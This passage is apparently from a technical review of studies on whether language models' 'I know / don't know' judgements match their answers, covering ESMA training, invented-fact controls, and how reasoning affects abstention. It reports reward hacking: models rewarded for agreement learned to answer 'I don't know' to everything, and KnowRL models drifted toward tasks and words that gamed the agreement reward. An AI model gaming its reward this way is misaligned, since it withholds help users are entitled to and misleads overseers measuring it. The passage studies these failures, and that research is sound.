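Park and colleagues also trained this model with each half of the reward separately. When rewarded only for agreement, it learned to reply "I don't know" to every direct question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. They reduced the size of each training step to avoid this, but accuracy still fell from 43% to 36%, while type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Rewarding only correct answers left d′ at 0.24. The joint reward raised d′ to 0.93 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

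Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself is easier still to exploit. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) had models write tasks and then judge eight times whether they could do each one. The reward was the share of judgements that matched the majority. The researchers did not check whether the model could do the task, so a model that called everything impossible would get the maximum reward. In practice, the models drifted towards tasks that were too simple or too complex, because certain words reliably produced agreement. Kale and Dhami filtered out near-duplicates, unnatural text and tasks with telltale words such as "video".

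With these filters, the score for keeping to an original judgement rose from 34% to 43% for a Llama model and from 39% to 48% for a Qwen model. Both models also became better at recognising unanswerable questions in the SelfAware dataset. The training made their judgements more stable, but whether those judgements matched the models' performance was not tested.

### How much the match improved

ESMA raised d′ in all five of the smaller open models that Park and colleagues trained. The last column follows from their published rates.

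| Model | Type-2 d′ | Accuracy | Correct answers called unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 43% → 42% | 42% → 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 36% → 51% | 77% → 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 50% → 61% | 52% → 19% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 → 0.92 | 47% → 56% | 80% → 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 → 0.89 | 54% → 56% | 83% → 27% |

After training, four of the models labelled far fewer of their correct answers unknown. Qwen2.5 1.5B did not, and its d′ rose because it labelled more of its wrong answers unknown. Omissions remained common in every model. Each trained model correctly answered between 28% and 37% of the questions it labelled unknown. The d′ scores ended up close together, between 0.89 and 1.02, regardless of where they started. Qwen2.5 14B, which started at 0.90, gained only 0.05.

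Some of the models also became more accurate, so changes in their answers could account for part of the improvement. But GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, raised the d′ of Qwen2.5 3B from 0.29 to 0.87 and left its accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that changes in the answers are not the main reason. This result also shows that the match can improve a great deal without an evolution strategy, although GRPO took about four times as much computing to train the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

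Training for a related goal can make the match worse. R-Tuning teaches a model to refuse questions outside its knowledge. Park and colleagues applied it to a version of Qwen2.5 1.5B that had not been trained to follow instructions. Raw agreement rose from 60% to 78%, but d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24 and accuracy halved to 21%. A model with that accuracy would reach 79% agreement by replying "No" to everything.

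The ESMA gains carried over to questions from other sources without further training. The d′ of Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.27 to 1.17 on FreebaseQA, from 0.34 to 0.84 on NQ Open and from 0.19 to 0.60 on WebQuestions. The model had therefore learned more than which TriviaQA topics it was good at.

### Transfer to "I don't know"

Park and colleagues then tested the models with the single prompt that permits "I don't know", which ESMA training had not included. For Qwen2.5 3B, agreement between correctness and the use of "I don't know" rose from 59.88% to 78.07%.

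A model that always abstained would score 100% on this measure, so it helps to look at the replies behind the figure:

| Reply from Qwen2.5 3B | Before ESMA | After ESMA |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 35% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | 25% | 37% |
| Wrong answer | 40% | 22% |

Wrong answers fell by almost half, which benefits users, but the trained model also withheld correct answers it could have given. It answered 51% of the questions correctly under the plain prompt and 41% when it could abstain. It lost about 28 correct answers for every 100 abstentions, up from about one before training. In Qwen2.5 7B, agreement rose from 60% to 67% entirely because the model gave more correct answers, and it used "I don't know" slightly less often than before.

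After training, Qwen2.5 3B's plain answer, meta reply and use of "I don't know" all agreed on 60% of questions, up from 29%. This is better evidence that the training had effects beyond the original prompts, because needless abstentions lower the score. Part of the rise came from a change in response bias. The rates at which the untrained model claimed knowledge in the two formats had limited the score to at most 43%, while the trained model claimed knowledge about equally often in both.

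### Invented facts

A model may have seen many questions about real people and places and could reply "Yes" whenever the names look familiar. To control for this, Park and colleagues used facts that no model could have seen before. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent events, write documents about them in styles such as news articles and blog posts, and produce questions and answers from each document.

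Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on half of the question-and-answer pairs and then applied ESMA using only TriviaQA. They never trained it to answer the meta question about the invented facts.

| Stage | Accuracy | Raw agreement | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 76.18% | 0.23 |
| After learning half the pairs | 51.64% | 53.92% | 0.20 |
| After ESMA on TriviaQA | 51.09% | 48.97% | 0.65 |

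Learning the invented facts left d′ roughly unchanged, and ESMA then raised it from 0.20 to 0.65. Park and colleagues conclude that ESMA connected the model's judgements to its new knowledge. They could not run the same test with reinforcement learning methods because those made the model forget the invented facts.

The raw agreement casts doubt on that conclusion. The trained model answered 51.09% of the questions correctly, so replying "No" to every question would have given 48.91% agreement. Its actual agreement was 48.97%. If the three scores come from the same replies, a d′ of 0.65 is possible only if the model replied "Yes" to fewer than one question in 1,000. It would then have called nearly all of its new knowledge unknown, and the d′ would depend on a few replies. The AUROC of its "Yes" and "No" probabilities would show whether it could distinguish the questions it answered correctly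 from the rest even while replying "No" to nearly all of them, but Park and colleagues report only d′ for this test.

Even a reliable d′ would not rule out familiarity as the explanation. Accuracy rose to about 50% because the model had learned half the pairs, so the questions it got right were mostly ones it had studied, and those it got wrong were mostly new to it. A model could separate the two groups by recognising questions from its training, without checking whether it could recall the answers. The control excludes familiarity from before the experiment, but not the familiarity that this training created.

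The strength of that cue depends on which half of the dataset the model studied, and Park and colleagues do not explain how they chose that half. The dataset has several questions about each event. If the model studied every question about some events and none about others, it could tell from an invented name alone whether it had studied a question. If the researchers chose questions at random, the same names would appear in both halves, and the model would have to recognise the particular question.

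A better control would make the two halves equally familiar. The researchers could show the model every question equally often, but give the answer for only half of them and ask for a translation of the rest. If the model then said "Yes" more often to the questions whose answers it had learned, familiarity with the questions could not explain the difference. The researchers could also teach the facts through the documents, so that all the questions are new. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that training on the documents helped models answer the questions, although they warn that some of the gain may come from learning what the invented material is like in general.

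One strength of the existing control is that its facts are invented, so the model could not use a general sense of which facts are well known to work out which half it had studied. The design is therefore worth repeating with the familiarity problem fixed.

### What a trained match proves about untrained models

If training makes a model's "unknown" judgements match its answers better, this shows that a model of that size can learn to make better judgements about its answers, but not that it was already making them before training. Training may connect those judgements to information the model already had, or it may teach the model to produce that information.

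Some evidence suggests that the information was there before training. Before ESMA, the "Yes" and "No" probabilities of the three smaller Qwen2.5 models contained some information about correctness, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.68. After training, all three were at about 0.75. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the largest 10% of the weight changes were enough to raise d′ from 0.20 to 0.75. This fits the idea that the model needed only a limited adjustment, but a limited adjustment can also add a new ability.

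Park and colleagues found these influential weights spread fairly evenly through the model, whereas Fu and colleagues found that judgement training mostly changed the late layers. These results do not contradict each other, because the methods differ and ESMA adds random changes everywhere. Together they give little support to the idea that every model already has a part for judging its knowledge, which training only switches on.

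Two Llama 2 models did not improve at all when Fu and colleagues trained them on facts and on judgements. Their AUROC was exactly 0.500 every time. A model gets this score if it gives every question the same probability of "Yes", so the training may have produced a constant reply. The result therefore does not prove that the models lacked usable information about their knowledge.

A simple extension would test whether a trained judgement depends on the model's own knowledge. Researchers could teach two identical copies of an ESMA-trained model different halves of a set of invented facts, keeping every question equally familiar to both. If it does, each copy should answer "Yes" mainly for the half it was taught. Running the same test on copies without ESMA would show how much of this ability the model had before ESMA.

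The original models were also "untrained" only in a relative sense, since they had already learned to follow instructions. Developers may train commercial models to admit ignorance and later update their knowledge, and an omission in a released model could come from either step. To find out which, a tester would need copies of the model from before and after each step, which usually only the developer has.

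## What changes when the model reasons first

A non-reasoning model replies "Yes" or "No" to the meta question before writing any part of an answer, so its judgement is a prediction of whether it can answer. A reasoning model can try the direct question first and base its judgement on that attempt. For example, if a tester asks whether it knows which type of coal is brown and fibrous, it can write "lignite" in its reasoning, decide that this looks right and then reply "Yes".

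When the model reasons first, putting the two prompts in separate conversations no longer keeps them independent. The model can't see its answer to the direct question, but it can produce that answer again while reasoning about the meta question. Agreement then depends largely on how consistently the model answers and how well it checks its work, so it is weak evidence that the model could have predicted the result without attempting the direct question.

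Reasoning does not guarantee agreement either, because the model judges one attempt and the tester grades another. Suppose a model solves a type of problem in 70% of its attempts and always recognises whether an attempt has succeeded. It will reply "Yes" to the meta question 70% of the time and answer the direct question correctly just as often. If the attempts are independent, the judgement will match the separate answer in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, and 70% of the "No" replies will be omissions.

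### From forecast to report

Fu and colleagues measured how a model's judgement changes as it sees more of its own solution. They used Qwen2.5 7B with the trained feeling-of-knowing channel and 440 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. After the model wrote a solution to each problem, they showed it increasing portions of that solution. They recorded its "can answer" score each time and checked how well the score separated correct solutions from incorrect ones.

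| Share of the reasoning shown | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Gap between average scores for correct and incorrect solutions | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The model's judgements were only slightly better than chance when it saw only the problem. With all the reasoning visible, it gave a correct solution a higher score than an incorrect one about 91% of the time. More than half of the gain came from the last quarter of the reasoning, where a solution usually reaches its answer, so the model may have been checking a nearly finished answer rather than getting better at forecasting.

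The researchers did not run this test on the original model, so the same gain may not occur without the extra training. The starting point of 0.60 may also be unusually low. The paper's main training used factual questions, and on new trivia questions the channel reached 0.770 from the question alone, which would leave less room for improvement.

An earlier graph in the same paper also shows AUROC rising as Qwen2.5 7B writes more of its solution to MATH problems. That AUROC measures how well the score at each point predicts the model's own final "Yes" or "No", so it would be high even if every final judgement were wrong. It must approach 1 by the end, when the score and the final judgement are almost the same thing. The graph shows the model's judgement settling as it writes, and only the experiment with 440 problems tests whether that judgement is right.

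### Comparing the two modes

Li and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning switched on and off. The table shows its scores on the knowledge-boundary task in both modes, as well as scores for two pairs of related models that differ in training as well as in whether they reason.

| Without reasoning | Score | With reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 65.9 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 56.3 |
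| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 32.8 | GPT-5 Thinking | 56.3 |

The published column labelled "self-awareness" appears to contain only this task. The researchers left the other self-awareness tasks out of the version they gave to people, and most of the models' scores on that version are multiples of 1/75, which is what 15 questions asked five times each would produce.

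Gemini's score fell by almost 10 points with reasoning, while the scores of the other two pairs rose by 20 or more. Because the score is raw agreement, better answers could explain both changes even if the judgements became no more or less informative. A model that always replied "No" would fall from 65.9 to 56.3 if reasoning raised its accuracy from 34.1% to 43.7%. A model that always replied "Yes" would rise from 37.1 to 57.3 if reasoning raised its accuracy from 37.1% to 57.3%.

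The Gemini comparison is still the most useful of the three because only the mode differs. To tell whether reasoning improved or worsened the judgement, a tester would need the four counts for each mode, and preferably a comparison of type-2 d′.

### Abstaining from unanswerable questions

Researchers have more often studied how reasoning affects abstention. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench*. Some questions rest on a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, and others leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. The researchers also made mathematics and science problems unanswerable by deleting the context before the final question.

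The comparison paired two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were further trained from. DeepSeek R1 Distill came from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen2.5 32B. Each reasoning model could write up to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning before its final answer. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained in its final answer. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out the missing information also counted as abstaining.

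The reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average. They were also worse at it in mathematics and science, where their training had made them more accurate.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the 24% figure averages only two pairs of models. The models in each pair also have different weights, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of reasoning before the reply. Another language model classified which replies were abstentions. It was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample, but the sample came from two non-reasoning models, so its accuracy on the reasoning models is less certain.

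In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the weights fixed and varied the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, the model became more accurate on answerable problems, but it abstained about as often on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend. Changing the reasoning-effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results, and the researchers could not see what that setting did inside the model.

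*DeclineCraft* (2026) provides a stronger comparison by testing 13 models that can reason first or reply directly using the same weights. Each model answered every unanswerable question in both modes. When the models had no documents to consult, reasoning lowered their average rate of correct abstention by 14 percentage points (p = 0.001). The drop can therefore occur without a change in weights, although all these models had already learned to reason.

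When the researchers supplied documents from a search, reasoning raised correct abstention by an average of 11.6 points in six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average in the other seven models. In five models, mostly from the Qwen3 family, reasoning turned some attempted answers into abstentions.

Part of the fall comes from how *DeclineCraft* classifies replies. Models that reasoned were more likely to deny a question's premise, for example by saying that an event never happened, than to admit that they could not verify it. The benchmark does not count such a denial as a correct abstention because the model is claiming more than it can establish. The 14-point fall therefore does not mean 14 more fabricated answers per 100 questions, and a user may be better off with a denial than with an invented date.

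Smaller studies report weaker effects. On medical questions, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that switching on reasoning in Qwen models slightly raised accuracy and made them a little less likely to abstain. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested questions about what a robot can see, and found that reasoning slightly improved abstention in small models, such as one with 2 billion parameters, but made it worse in models with 8 to 32 billion.

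None of these studies is a paired test, so their results cannot show how reasoning affects the omission share. AbstentionBench also includes answerable questions, but it asks the model each question directly and does not collect a separate judgement to compare with the answer.

### How judgement can improve while abstention falls

Reasoning can increase both a model's sensitivity and its readiness to say "Yes". Suppose a non-reasoning model replies "Yes" to 70% of the questions it answers correctly and 30% of those it answers wrongly, which gives a type-2 d′ of 1.05. With reasoning, the rates rise to 97% and 50%, and d′ rises to 1.88. The model now separates its right answers from its wrong ones better, but it replies "No" to only half of the questions it gets wrong, down from 70%.

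A model that reasons first can also answer a different question from the one the user asked. For the prednisone question, it might assume that the dog weighs 10 kilograms, calculate a dose of 50 mg and correctly find no mistake in the arithmetic. It would still miss the reason to abstain, which is that the user never gave the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often filled in missing context in this way.

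The researchers found more expressions of uncertainty when the judge also read the models' reasoning, but the models still gave definite final answers. In Nelson and Narens's terms, this looks like monitoring without control. However, including the reasoning also made the judge flag more answerable questions as abstentions. The developers of s1.1 had trained it to write "Wait" and criticise itself at length, so some of the doubt may be a habit rather than a sign that it had detected a problem.

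Training may explain why a model that expresses doubt in its reasoning still gives an answer. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* argues that if training rewards only correct answers, it selects against abstention everywhere, because only a guess has a chance of being rewarded. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) adds that such training often assumes every problem has a valid solution.

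Results from Tülu 3, a family of models with a public version from each stage of training, fit this explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved during the earlier stages, except on questions with missing context. It then fell after the stage that rewarded answers a program could verify.

A different reward can avoid the fall. In the last stage of their training method, Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B write a short piece of reasoning, judge whether it could answer, and then either answer or explain why it could not. The model earned 2 points for a correct answer to an answerable question and 0.5 for a valid explanation of why it could not answer an unanswerable one. It lost 1.5 or 2 points for a wrong answer, depending on whether the question was answerable, and 1 point for refusing an answerable question.

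On new trivia questions, this stage reduced the share of wrong answers that the model claimed to know from 48% to 43%, while the share of correct answers it called unknown stayed at about 18%. The improvement is modest, and the model judged and answered in one reply, but the result suggests that reasoning need not make a model abstain less.

In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with little loss of precision. At least part of the problem therefore seems to be the models' threshold for answering, although the researchers doubt that a prompt can fix how the models reason about uncertainty.

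### Rules for a paired test

A tester should run the judgement prompt and the answer prompt in the same mode, either both with reasoning or both without. Suppose that without reasoning, a model answers 300 of 1,000 questions correctly and its judgements are perfect, so it replies "No" to the other 700. With reasoning, it answers the same 300 and another 300 correctly. If the tester compares the original judgements with the new answers, 300 of the 700 "No" replies (43%) count as omissions, even though every judgement was accurate for the model without reasoning.

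Mixing modes can still be useful if a developer wants a quick judgement to predict which questions a model will solve when it has time to reason. The developer should then mention the reasoning in the meta question, as in "Would you answer this correctly if you could work through it first?", and label the result in the report as a forecast across modes.

The tester needs to check both prompts for reported reasoning tokens, as in the EHQ-3000 study, and also treat any visible working before the judgement as reasoning, even if it is brief or incomplete. If a model replies to the meta question with "Brown coal is called lignite, so yes", it has retrieved the answer before giving its judgement, even if the provider reports no reasoning tokens. A model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the "yes" only if it comes first. Even part of the reasoning can make a difference.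 In the MATH experiment, the first quarter of it raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.66.

For a reasoning model, the probability of "Yes" at the end of the reasoning may only reflect the conclusion the model has just reached. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to reason before judging, its scores moved almost entirely to 0 or 1, and changing the threshold made little difference. Running the meta prompt about 20 times, with new reasoning each time, gives a better estimate of how often the model would reply "Yes". The direct prompt needs the same number of runs.

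Results from one mode should not be used to describe the other, even when the weights are identical. If a model has an omission share of 40% without reasoning, its share with reasoning could be higher or lower, because its answers, judgements and threshold may all differ. A tester who needs both figures has to run the full test in each mode and report the four counts separately.
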